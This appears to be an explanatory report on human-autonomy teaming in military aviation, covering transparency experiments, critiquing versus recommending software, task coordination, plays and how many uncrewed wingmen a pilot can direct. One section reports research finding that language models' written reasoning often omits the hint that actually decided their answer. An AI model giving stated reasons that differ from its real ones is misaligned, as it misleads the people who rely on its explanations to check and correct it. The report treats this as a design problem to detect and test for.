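In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues do not require levels of transparency to build on each other in this way, and suggest that a person who is short of time may need only levels 1 and 3. Nobody had tested this suggestion when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the evidence for the Australian defence department in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

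The patrol shows a risk in omitting level 2. The autonomy makes its request because of a radar signal, and the pilot needs to know about that signal even if she doesn't want the pictures, because she may decide to stop the helicopter. Leaving out the reason would save her a few seconds of reading, but she would miss the most important fact in the message. An agent's reasons often include new information about the world, so a designer who has to shorten a message should cut the least urgent information, whatever its level.

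Chen and colleagues think a good display should show when an agent is unreliable, so they don't expect transparency to raise trust in every case. They judge a display by whether people accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. They also allow for a less obvious failure, in which the pilot rightly rejects a suggestion but replaces it with something that doesn't work either.

### What the experiments found

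*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model on people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended one. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of each eight, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

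The lowest level of transparency showed only the basic plan. The next added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and coverage. The highest also showed uncertainty, such as fog that might affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount. The percentages below come from Bhaskara, with the first column calculated from the gains she reports.

| What participants did | Basic plan | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
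|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation | 55% | 67% | 81% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have got five out of eight missions right. Participants given only the basic plan averaged about five and a half, so their own judgement added very little. When they were also given reasons and uncertainty, they averaged nearly seven. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

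Participants who rejected the recommended plan could replace it more easily than a pilot could, because they had only one alternative and it was ready to use. A pilot may have to think of a new plan in flight, so a bad replacement, the failure that Chen and colleagues describe, is much more likely.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found a more uneven benefit. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions, with advice that was correct 75% of the time. In half the missions, extra displays showed how the software had scored each vehicle. The last column gives the effect size as partial eta squared, for which 0.06 counts as medium and 0.14 as large.

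| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% | No reliable difference |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 0.09 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |

The students did not get better at rejecting bad advice, even though the displays contained the evidence they needed. If the software had overlooked rain, for example, its graph had no rain symbol. The students also became more inclined to agree with the software in general, so a detailed explanation can evidently reassure people who don't check it. Tatasciore and Loft had seen the same increase in agreement in earlier experiments.

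The two rates combined suggest that the students made the right choice in about 82.5 per cent of missions with low transparency and 86.5 per cent with high. During practice missions without advice, they had chosen correctly about 83 per cent of the time. Advice with little explanation therefore saved them a couple of seconds but hardly improved their accuracy, and practice may explain some of the time saved.

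Tatasciore and colleagues also told about half the students how confident the software was in each piece of advice. "Highly confident" meant the advice was right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate. Overall, students with the labels did no better than students without them.

They did use the labels. When the software was somewhat confident, they caught 74 per cent of its errors and chose correctly in about 82 per cent of missions, compared with 60 per cent if they had always agreed with it. When it was highly confident, they caught only 64 per cent of its errors and rejected some good advice. They then chose correctly about 88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always agreed. A pilot can thus use a label to decide when checking is worthwhile, but not what to check.

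In an earlier experiment on in-flight icing, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a continually updated measure of the software's confidence. These pilots were less prone to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only the software's overall reliability. But many of them made it a rule to reject all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

More information sometimes worsened performance. In one experiment that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy and an agent advised them to change route. They accepted bad advice less often when they were given the reason for it, such as dense fog. Adding when the agent had received that information cancelled the improvement, apparently because participants couldn't tell what the time implied. In another experiment, participants planned a route for a team of soldiers and a robot. They spent longer at each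 checkpoint when the display gave reasons, and used more fuel when it also showed the predicted consequences of each route.

The other two studies that measured response time found no delay. Only one of the experiments Bhaskara reviews measured situation awareness. Participants watched a robot that accompanied a squad, and the experimenters paused the simulation to question them. Showing predicted outcomes improved participants' comprehension and projection but not their perception, and also showing uncertainty brought no further gain.

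People's opinions of a display are a poor guide to its value. Stowers and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, found that when an interface showed uncertainty, participants performed better but seemed to find it less usable. A programme that chose a cockpit display by asking pilots which they preferred could pick the one they perform worse with.

Some evidence comes from professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The wider reviews that Tatasciore and colleagues cite also link transparency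 to better use of automation without increasing time or workload.

The evidence that a cockpit display should give reasons is fairly good, but the evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. The finding of no extra workload needs the most caution, because the students in Tatasciore's study sat at one monitor with nothing else to do, whereas a pilot would have to read the same graphs while flying a jet. Bhaskara lists the effect of added workload among the questions still to be tested.

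### Advice before the decision or criticism after it

Software can recommend a plan before the pilot has one, or wait until she has chosen and point out problems. In 1994 Layton, Smith and McCoy tested both approaches with 30 airline pilots rerouting in flight to avoid bad weather. In one version, the pilot sketched a route and the computer calculated its consequences. In another, the pilot could also ask for a route that met certain limits. The third version proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. When the computer's route was poor, pilots who had seen it were more likely to adopt it than pilots who had worked out their own.

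Those pilots had the means to find something better, so laziness alone does not explain the bias. According to the US Air Force report, people treat a recommendation as one more piece of information and combine it with what they already know. A wrong recommendation therefore influences even a pilot who intends to judge for herself, and considering it can slow her decision. A pilot given a proposed route also tends to ask only whether anything is wrong with it, whereas without one she would have to ask where the weather is and which routes avoid it.

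In the same report, Endsley concludes that software that critiques a person's decisions works much better, and that it eliminates the bias because it comments after the person has decided. Critiquing also makes good use of computers, which can quickly simulate a plan under many conditions and look for those in which it fails.

"Eliminates" is too strong. The sketching tool in the 1994 experiment calculated consequences but left the pilot to find the objections, so it wasn't fully a critic. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues later tested a full critic with technologists identifying antibodies in blood, and the technologists made fewer errors when they used it. But the study compared criticism with no help, not with advice. A critic can also be wrong and lead a pilot to abandon a good plan, and it is no use to a pilot who has no time to form a plan.

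The choice between recommendation and criticism should depend on the time available and the quality of the software. A pilot with a missile seconds away needs a recommendation, but criticism is safer when she has a few minutes and the software has known gaps. Some current projects are testing recommendations. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from the company Helsing, which manoeuvred the aircraft in long-range combat exercises and cued the pilot to fire. The pilot still decides whether to fire, but the cue is advice given before that decision, so the evidence about bias applies to it.

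On the patrol, the pilot approves the pictures at once and then makes her own plan for the helicopter. It will wait behind a hill for seven minutes and pass the quarry at 10:51. The autonomy criticizes this plan because the uncrewed aircraft must leave by 10:50, even if it uses the extra fuel she has allowed, so the helicopter would pass with nobody watching. She shortens the wait to five minutes. If the autonomy had started by recommending a five-minute wait, she might have accepted it without asking whether the helicopter should go at all.

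### How the autonomy learns what the pilot has decided

Software needs access to a plan to criticise it. Chen and colleagues' model covers only messages from the agent to the person, but the pilot's decisions also have to reach the autonomy. The pilot radios her instructions to the helicopter. If nothing passes them on to the autonomy, it will plan for the helicopter at 10:44 and send the uncrewed aircraft home at 10:45, four minutes before the helicopter is now due to pass the quarry.

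The pilot can enter the change as a command, as she would a new goal. But she is likely to forget, because from her point of view she has already told somebody.

Pilots can communicate decisions more quickly by speaking. The Eurofighter Typhoon already accepts spoken commands, though not for releasing weapons or lowering the landing gear, and the US Air Force report mentions voice recognition in the F-35. Older voice systems recognise a fixed set of phrases. Software built on a language model could accept ordinary speech, so a pilot would not have to remember the approved wording under stress.

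Small errors in speech recognition add up. If a recogniser gets 98 words in 100 right, and its errors are independent, it will get all of a ten-word order right only 82 per cent of the time. Some mistakes are harmless, but turning "five minutes" into "nine minutes" is not. Even a perfectly recognised order can be ambiguous. "Hold there", for example, could apply to the helicopter, the camera or the uncrewed aircraft. The software should therefore convert speech into an order that specifies an aircraft, an action and a time, and read that order back before acting on anything important.

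Observation requires no effort from the pilot. The autonomy could see on the data link that the helicopter has stopped behind a hill and infer that it is waiting. But an engine problem or a decision to turn back could also produce the same track, and each of these requires a different departure time. Observation is more useful for noticing that something has changed than for finding out what the pilot has decided. The autonomy can use its inference to prompt a question, as it did when she turned the camera back to the wood.

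A read-back can cover more than orders. Bhaskara describes a 2013 model by Joseph Lyons that includes what Lyons calls robot-of-human transparency, in which the machine displays its assessment of who is responsible for which task and of the person's condition, such as fatigue or distress. For decisions, one line on the display may be enough: "Helicopter passes quarry 10:49. Leaving 10:49, landing with 320 pounds." The pilot can check that against her intention in a couple of seconds.

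### When the stated reason is not the real one

All this assumes that the autonomy reports the true reasons for its decisions. Hand-written software usually does, because the designer can have it record which rules and figures led to a choice. A neural network computes its output through millions or billions of numerical weights, without producing such a record. Designers normally use a further process to explain the output, and that explanation can be wrong even when the output is right.

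A common way to explain an image network's output is to colour the parts of the picture that seem to have influenced it most. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested several such methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, which should have changed the explanations completely. Some widely used methods produced nearly the same explanations as before, so they were largely tracing edges in the picture and revealed little about what the network had learned. A pilot could not tell this by looking at the coloured picture.

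Language models have a related problem because they can write fluent reasons for anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment in 2025 in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages should not be applied to a cockpit assistant built today, but the result still shows that written reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

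*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists explainability among its main unsolved challenges. When the autonomy communicates a decision, an explanation could also mislead the pilot. Students in Tatasciore's study became more willing to agree with software that explained itself, but no better at catching its errors. A plausible but false reason could have the same effect, leaving the pilot worse off than with no reason at all.

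Designers can test an explanation by changing the input. If the software gives one feature as the reason for its answer, removing that feature should change the answer. On the patrol, the recognition software reports a launcher in the 10:42 picture of the quarry, with a score of 82 out of 100, and gives a long raised tube as its reason. When the software blanks out the tube and runs again, the score only falls to 80, but blanking out the vehicle tracks in the mud lowers it to 31. The score therefore depended mainly on the tracks, which are common in a quarry and are weak evidence of a launcher.

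This test is rough, because a picture with a grey patch is unlike any in the network's training data, and the patch itself may lower the score. It is better to run such tests thousands of times before the aircraft flies, and to give the pilot only the kinds of reasons that have passed. In flight, the display can fall back on facts that don't depend on the network's explanations, such as how often the software has been right about similar pictures.

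The autonomy therefore stops citing the tube as a reason and reports that the score depends mostly on tracks. The pilot examines the picture herself and at 10:43:30 identifies a drilling rig. She still cannot explain the radar signal, so she keeps the helicopter behind the hill.

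## Coordinating tasks that depend on one another

At 10:44 on the patrol, the rescue helicopter is still behind its hill, one minute's flight from the quarry. A rock wall hid the quarry's eastern end from the camera, so the pilot wants a picture of that end before the helicopter goes past. As a precaution, she also orders the uncrewed aircraft to jam the launcher's radar during the pass. There are now four tasks: take the picture, check it, send the helicopter and jam the radar.

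Even after the pilot and the autonomy have shared their planned actions, their joint plan can fail if one is late with a task and the other isn't informed. Task alignment, the last of Endsley's four operations, is meant to prevent this.

### Three kinds of dependence

Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston compared coordination across fields from economics to computer science, and in 1994 defined it as managing the dependencies between activities. Three of the dependencies they described occur on the patrol.

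One task may need the output of another. The pilot cannot check a picture that the autonomy has not yet taken. If she does not know the picture is late, she will wait at her display when she could be doing something else. Worse, she may mistake the 10:42 picture, which is still on the display and shows nothing dangerous, for the new one. The output must also be usable. She cannot finish the check if cloud covers half the quarry in the picture, even if the picture arrives on time.

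Two tasks may need the same resource. The uncrewed aircraft uses one antenna both to listen for radar signals and to jam them, so it cannot detect them while it is jamming. A pilot who does not know that the jamming has started could take the lack of signals to mean the launcher has switched off its radar.

An aircraft's flight path is a shared resource too, if two parties can set it. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 27 people, most of whom had never flown, in a simulated surveillance aircraft with an AI pilot. In one mode, the aircraft flew at once to any point the participant clicked on. In another, a click was only a request, and if the AI could not comply, it displayed an alert and continued its search pattern. In a third, the AI flew to the chosen point but went around ships that might shoot, and it showed the detour in advance. Each rule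 settles who controls the flight path. From the alert or the displayed detour, the participant also learns what happened to her request, which she needs to know if her next task depends on it.

Finally, two tasks may have to happen together. The jamming protects the helicopter only while the helicopter is in view of the quarry, and the jammer overheats after 60 seconds. If the helicopter is late and the autonomy starts jamming at the planned time, the pilot and the autonomy may each do their task correctly and still leave the helicopter exposed.

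### Who can do a task, and who can help

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) describe a method that designers can use to look for dependencies between tasks before the flight. They argue that assigning tasks does not coordinate them, so even a designer who has assigned them well must still plan how to coordinate them.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies from soft ones. A dependency is hard if a party lacks something it needs for the task, and soft if the party could do the task alone but would do better with help. Warnings and progress reports ("I'm running late") usually serve soft dependencies. Johnson and colleagues have observed that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies.

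The analysis starts by dividing the job into tasks and listing the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources each requires. For each task, the designer names a performer and rates that performer as reliable, not fully reliable, able to do only part of the task, or unable to do it. The designer then rates whether the other party could provide essential help, improve reliability, improve efficiency, or add nothing. Finally, the designer swaps the roles and repeats the ratings to identify the alternative ways to do the task.

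For each kind of help worth supporting, the designer works out three requirements, which apply to people as well as machines.

- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task.
- Predictability: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

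The table below applies the analysis to the patrol, with one performer for each task.

| Task | Performer | Help from the other party | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the eastern end | Autonomy; not fully reliable in cloud | Pilot can choose another angle (reliability) | Aircraft's position, and the cloud | When the picture will arrive | Pilot can change the angle |
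| Check the picture | Pilot; reliable | Autonomy can mark vehicles (efficiency) | Which parts each has examined | When she will finish | Pilot can ask for a closer picture |
| Send the helicopter | Pilot; reliable | Autonomy can warn her of the fuel limit (reliability) | Whether the helicopter has left | When it will come into view | Pilot can hold it behind the hill |
| Jam the radar | Autonomy; cannot decide alone when to start | Pilot decides when the helicopter goes (essential) | Whether the jammer is on | Starts 30 seconds after the helicopter leaves | Pilot can delay or stop it |

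The autonomy has to follow the pilot's progress in sending the helicopter, because its jamming depends on when the helicopter leaves. Sending the helicopter is the easiest task to overlook, since the pilot can do it well by herself.

An empty cell under "help" would also be useful. Johnson and colleagues found that the operator of a remotely operated walking robot could do almost nothing to help it balance, because signals took at least half a second to arrive. They therefore put a great deal of work into the walking software. They wrote no software for recognising a hose, because the operator could do that easily.

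A remedy can create a new dependency. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a guide dog, which makes up for its owner's lack of sight but then needs the owner to control where it goes. Similarly, once the software starts marking vehicles on the picture, the pilot needs to know whether an unmarked area is empty or the software has not examined it yet. The designer therefore has to go through the table again after every change.

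The walking robot was an entry in DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams operated simulated humanoid robots. The team that used coactive design won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up had 39. The result is encouraging, but the teams differed in much more than their design methods, and the winners' walking software may have mattered as much as their teamwork. The operators also had up to 30 minutes for each attempt, while the pilot has about four minutes before the helicopter is due to leave. An interdependence table has no column for time, so a designer also needs a timeline.

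### A picture fifty seconds late

The pilot plans to spend 90 seconds checking the picture and then 30 seconds briefing the helicopter's crew. The helicopter will leave the hill at 10:48 at the earliest. It will come into view of the quarry 40 seconds after leaving and stay in view for 40 seconds. The jamming will start ten seconds before the helicopter comes into view and stop ten seconds after it passes out of view, lasting 60 seconds in all. The uncrewed aircraft will then fly home.

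Cloud drifts over the quarry, so the uncrewed aircraft has to fly a wider circle to see the eastern end. At 10:45:10, the autonomy can calculate that the picture will be 50 seconds late. The table compares what happens if the autonomy does not warn the pilot with what happens if it does.

| Event | Planned | Late, no warning | Late, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture arrives | 10:45:30 | 10:46:20 | 10:46:20 |
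| Pilot finishes checking it | 10:47:00 | 10:47:50 | 10:47:50 |
| Pilot finishes briefing the crew | 10:47:30 | 10:48:20 | 10:45:50 |
| Helicopter leaves the hill | 10:48:00 | 10:48:20 | 10:48:00 |
| Helicopter is in view | 10:48:40 to 10:49:20 | 10:49:00 to 10:49:40 | 10:48:40 to 10:49:20 |
| Jamming needed | 10:48:30 to 10:49:30 | 10:48:50 to 10:49:50 | 10:48:30 to 10:49:30 |
| Uncrewed aircraft lands with | 310 lb | 303 lb | 310 lb |

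The plan has 30 spare seconds between the end of the briefing and the helicopter's departure, so without a warning, the picture's 50-second delay holds up the helicopter by 20 seconds.

If the autonomy had set the jammer by the clock, the twenty-second delay would leave the helicopter in view and unprotected for ten seconds after the jamming stopped at 10:49:30. The autonomy can't calculate the helicopter's new departure time from the known delay in its own picture, because the pilot might check the picture faster than usual or decide to wait. It should therefore start the jamming 30 seconds after the data link shows the helicopter leaving.

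The delay also uses up most of the fuel margin, because the uncrewed aircraft now has to stay until 10:49:50 and its limit is 10:50. If the picture had been more than 60 seconds late, she would have had to either cut the jamming short or let the aircraft exceed its fuel limit.

With a warning at 10:45:10, the pilot can brief the crew while she waits and tell them to hold for her final word. She finishes checking the picture at 10:47:50, finds only an empty shed, and sends the helicopter on time. This is a soft dependency because the warning saves 20 seconds, but she could have done without it.

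### A software pilot in a crew of three

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes experiments in which researchers at Arizona State University tested whether software could manage this kind of coordination. Crews of three flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets. The navigator planned the route and sent the pilot the restrictions on height and speed. The pilot then agreed a suitable height and speed with the photographer, who took the picture and told the other two whether it was good. Each target therefore required information, negotiation and feedback, in that order.

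The researchers first studied all-human crews. They had ten crews talk over an intercom and ten use text chat, because the software they planned to use handled text better than speech. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a chat message. The two groups' scores did not differ reliably, but shorter lags were associated with better scores.

In a second experiment, 20 crews had a human pilot in another room, and the researchers told half of the crews that the pilot was software. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), an early report, gave the preliminary observation that these crews ignored the pilot and wrote to it tersely. The full results do not support the idea that they ignored it, since they sent about as many messages as the other crews. They also liked their pilot better and scored about the same. Most of them later said they had suspected a human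 pilot, though the question invited that answer. Believing that the pilot is software therefore seems to matter less to the result than how the pilot behaves.

The third experiment used real software as the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built it on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and skill, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. The other two crew members still had to phrase their messages according to a template, which people would not need with a current language model. The software is now outdated, but the coordination problem it exposed does not depend on how well a pilot reads English.

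Thirty crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. The pilot was the software in some crews, a novice in others, and in the rest an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right time. Each crew began a mission with 1,000 points and lost points for faults such as missed targets and time spent with a warning showing.

| Pilot | Average crew score | Over the five missions | Efficiency in dealing with targets |
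|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 293 | Fell | Lowest |
| Novice | 249 | No reliable change | Middle |
| Experimenter | 398 | Rose | Highest |

The software's lead over the novices is small enough to be due to chance. It may also be overstated, because the software stopped responding to its crew in four missions, and the researchers treated those scores as missing and estimated them statistically. That is reasonable for studying coordination, but a commander deciding whether to use the software as a wingman would want the failures counted.

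The software's flying score averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple programs as its crewmates, compared with 767 for human pilots. With people as crewmates, it scored lower than the novices. It could evidently fly the aircraft well as long as its crewmates behaved as its designers expected, so a test without human crewmates is a poor guide to how it will perform with them.

Cooke and colleagues distinguish pulling information (asking for it) from pushing it (offering it before anyone asks). The crews with the software pilot pulled more than they pushed. In the second experiment, the all-human crews offered more updates on their own status as they gained experience, and they seemed to ask fewer questions. The crews with the software pilot were still coordinating as beginners do.

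Pulling information is slow because it takes two messages. At the average lag in the chat experiment, a question and its answer would wait a total of 21 seconds to be opened, while an offered message would wait half as long. Pulling also requires a person to realise that she needs the information. On the patrol, the pilot would have had no reason to ask about cloud at 10:45:10.

The results do not prove that pushing information raised the scores of the experimenter's crews, because the experimenter also asked questions on schedule and flew better than the novices. Some of the gap of about 150 points between these crews and the novices' must come from flying skill. A trial in which the same pilot sometimes offered information and sometimes waited for questions would measure the effect of pushing more directly. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is the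 journal article comparing the three kinds of crew.

Later experiments in the series mostly replaced the software with a hidden person playing its part, a technique known as the Wizard of Oz. Cooke argued in a 2019 keynote that this lets concerns about teamwork drive the development of autonomy. McNeese, Demir and colleagues used the technique in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* and found that trust was related to team performance. It is hard to know which causes which, because a crew may trust its pilot less after scoring badly. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021) used the same technique in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* to study how trust relates to pushing information, in both routine and degraded conditions. Designers can use the technique to learn how a software teammate should behave, but the software itself still has to be built.

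### Plays

Offering information at the right time is easier if both parties already know who will need it. Christopher Miller, one of the designers of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed doing this with plays, an idea borrowed from American football. A play is a named bundle of tasks that everyone has learned in advance. Whoever calls it gives the name and a few details, and each player knows what to do and when.

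The pilot's plan for the quarry could be a play called "cover the pass". The uncrewed aircraft photographs the danger area, the pilot checks the picture, the helicopter leaves, and the jamming starts 30 seconds later. She would only have to enter the place, the helicopter's earliest departure time and the time by which the uncrewed aircraft must head home. The play already includes the rule linking the jamming to the helicopter's departure, so nobody has to think of it at 10:44.

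In 2005 Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues reported tests of plays in a simulated game of capture the flag, in which each participant supervised up to eight robots. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays, steer the robots from point to point by hand, or do both. Using plays raised their success rate and shortened the game when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. They did best with both plays and manual control, although their workload rose slightly.

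The result supports letting a pilot call plays while keeping her other controls. But in the game, the robots carried out the play while the participant supervised, so the game tested delegation better than coordination. In "cover the pass", the pilot has her own tasks, and the autonomy has to wait for her to finish them.

Johnson and colleagues learned that an operator needs to be able to preview the steps of a play and change them when something goes wrong. They recorded the sequence of movements with which their robot had once grasped and lifted a hose, then had the robot replay it as a script. The script often failed. The robot could not tell whether it had a proper grip, and the operator had no chance to check during the replay. The designers next let the operator step through the script and see each movement in advance, but after a failure she still had to abandon the script and make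 a new one. The final version also let her change, repeat or skip a step.

In the competition, the operator used about ten scripts in each of the five hose runs. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused nine times to check progress and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

They had also kept a tedious way to move the robot's arm joint by joint. It accounted for only one per cent of the arm commands, but without it three of the five runs would have failed. A designer who removed rarely used controls to simplify a cockpit could easily make the system much less reliable.

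A play for the patrol therefore needs points where the pilot can pause it, a display of the current step, and a rule for what happens when a step fails. For example, if cloud completely hides the quarry, the helicopter should stay behind the hill until the pilot decides what to do, even if the next step is due.

### Tasks queued in advance

Plays make it easy to queue several tasks in advance. In the US Air Force report, Endsley warns that queueing lowers situation awareness and leaves people further out of the loop than a system that involves them at each step. Her example is a flight management system in which the crew enters a series of waypoints. She advises designers to avoid queueing where they can, and otherwise to make the display more transparent and keep the pilot engaged.

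The likely reason is that queueing makes the pilot decide everything at the start, based on what she expects to happen, and leaves her little to do when each task begins. By then she may have forgotten her assumptions. A queue can also hide dependencies, since one late task may delay every task after it.

Queuing tasks is still sometimes useful. Airline crews routinely enter a whole route before take-off, and entering each waypoint as they reached it would add work at the busiest times. Endsley does not say how many queued tasks are too many, but the number probably matters less than what could change before they are carried out. A route through quiet airspace may stay valid for an hour, while a plan for passing a possible missile launcher may be out of date in less than two minutes.

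A sensible limit is to let the queue run until the next event that could change the plan, then ask the pilot to confirm the rest. At 10:44 she could queue the picture, the jamming and the flight home. If she sets the flight home for 10:49:30 and the helicopter leaves 20 seconds late, the uncrewed aircraft will turn away while the helicopter is still in view of the quarry. It would be better to set the flight home for when the jamming ends or 10:50, whichever comes first. When the helicopter leaves the hill, the autonomy should show her the resulting time for the flight home and the fuel the uncrewed aircraft will land with, so that she can still change the order.

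## Directing uncrewed wingmen from a crewed fighter

On the patrol, the autonomy flies a separate aircraft, and the pilot's only information about it comes over the data link. The US Air Force wants its fighter pilots to work this way routinely. It plans to have 500 combat-ready Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032 and a total fleet of 1,000, ExecutiveGov reports. An F-22 pilot may then have to keep track of several aircraft she can't see, over a link that an enemy will try to cut.

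### An aircraft the pilot cannot feel

A pilot learns a lot about her own jet without reading an instrument. She hears the engine change and feels the shaking that comes before a stall. Even the first officer at Nagoya could feel that the nose would not go down. An uncrewed wingman gives her none of these cues. She can learn about it only what a sensor measures, the link carries and a display shows.

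The information also arrives late. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers about 4,000 feet in five seconds, so a five-second-old position report is wrong by that distance. If the reports stop, a display that keeps showing the last one looks much like a display of an aircraft in steady flight. Designers should therefore also show how old the data is.

The pilot also can't take over flying the wingman, because of the delay and because she has her own jet to fly. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a study from the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research group, offers a useful way to see what she can still control. It divides an uncrewed aircraft's autonomy into core functions (flying and navigating), mission functions (such as running sensors and releasing weapons) and teaming functions (working with other aircraft), with five levels of autonomy in each.

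When an uncrewed wingman is directed from a fighter, its software has to handle the core functions almost all the time. Control can pass back and forth between the fighter's crew and the software only for mission and teaming functions, such as choosing where to search or checking a picture. If the software reaches its limits in a core function, nobody can take over, so it needs a safe fallback of its own.

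### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

To estimate how many machines one person can direct, robotics researchers use fan-out, a measure that Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed in the early 2000s. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine keeps performing acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to set it up for the next such period.

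Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a wingman can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's attention. It takes up 15 seconds in every 75, so a person with no other task could direct 75 / 15 = 5 wingmen. A fighter pilot also has to fly, watch her own radar and avoid being shot down. If these tasks leave 40 per cent of her time free, she has 30 seconds in every 75, which is enough to direct two wingmen.

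The estimate changes a lot when the inputs do.

| Situation | Calculation | No other task | 40% of time free |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | (60 + 15) / 15 | 5 | 2 |
| She needs 10 more seconds to recall what each aircraft was doing | (60 + 25) / 25 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| A threat appears, and each aircraft can work alone for only 15 seconds | (15 + 15) / 15 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Better software can work alone for 285 seconds | (285 + 15) / 15 | 20 | 8 |

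The third row is the most worrying. A threat tends to shorten the neglect time of every aircraft at once, so a pilot who was directing two wingmen can no longer keep up with one. The threat probably also takes up more of her time, which the table leaves out. A planner who measures neglect time on a quiet flight will give her more aircraft than she can direct under threat.

The formula also assumes that requests for attention never overlap. Suppose instead that each of five aircraft needs the operator a fifth of the time, at random. While she deals with one, the chance that at least one of the other four also needs her is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. With only two aircraft, the chance is 20 per cent. The true figures would be higher, since an aircraft that has to wait continues to need her.

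Mary Cummings and Mitchell studied this waiting in 2008. They distinguished delays that occur while the operator works out what is happening, while an aircraft queues behind others, and while an aircraft needs her but she hasn't noticed. In their simulation, including these delays cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, and failure to notice was the largest cause. Even with software that acted unless the operator objected, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. Fan-out therefore depends on situation awareness, although the formula has no term for it.

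In an earlier simulator experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had people redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight. They did about as well with 12 missiles as with eight, but worse with 16. Their performance also dropped when they were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time, so a planner should not fill all of a pilot's free time with wingmen. The participants had no aircraft of their own to fly, and a cruise missile takes less work to direct than a wingman in a fight, so a fighter pilot's limit is likely to be much lower than 12.

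Fan-out can also underestimate how many wingmen a pilot can direct, because it is calculated as if each one operated independently. If four wingmen can fly as a group and divide a task among themselves, the pilot can give all four one order, as when calling a play. The relevant number is then how many groups she can direct. But when something goes wrong, a group is harder to understand than a single aircraft, because she has to work out which member caused the problem and how the others responded.

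It isn't clear how many aircraft the Air Force expects a pilot to direct. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that proposed ratios range from three to eight uncrewed aircraft per crewed fighter. By the formula, if each interaction takes 15 seconds and 40 per cent of the pilot's time is free, each of three independent aircraft must work alone for about 98 seconds, and each of eight for nearly five minutes.

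On the patrol, one uncrewed aircraft and the helicopter that depended on it took up most of the pilot's attention from 10:41 to 10:48. A second wingman with an equally urgent problem would have had to wait.

### The test flights of 2026

The Air Force is buying two types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. (The Y marks a prototype, and the production versions drop it.) Other companies supply the mission software, which decides how to carry out an order and sends the resulting commands to the aircraft's own flight controls.

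The first flights with this software tested whether it worked with the aircraft. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours in February 2026 with software from Collins Aerospace. The autonomy was switched on from a ground console, and an operator then sent mission-level commands. In the same month, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew on the YFQ-44A for the first time. Taylor (2026) reports in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* that this test included in-flight mission updates, which a wingman needs when its pilot's goal changes.

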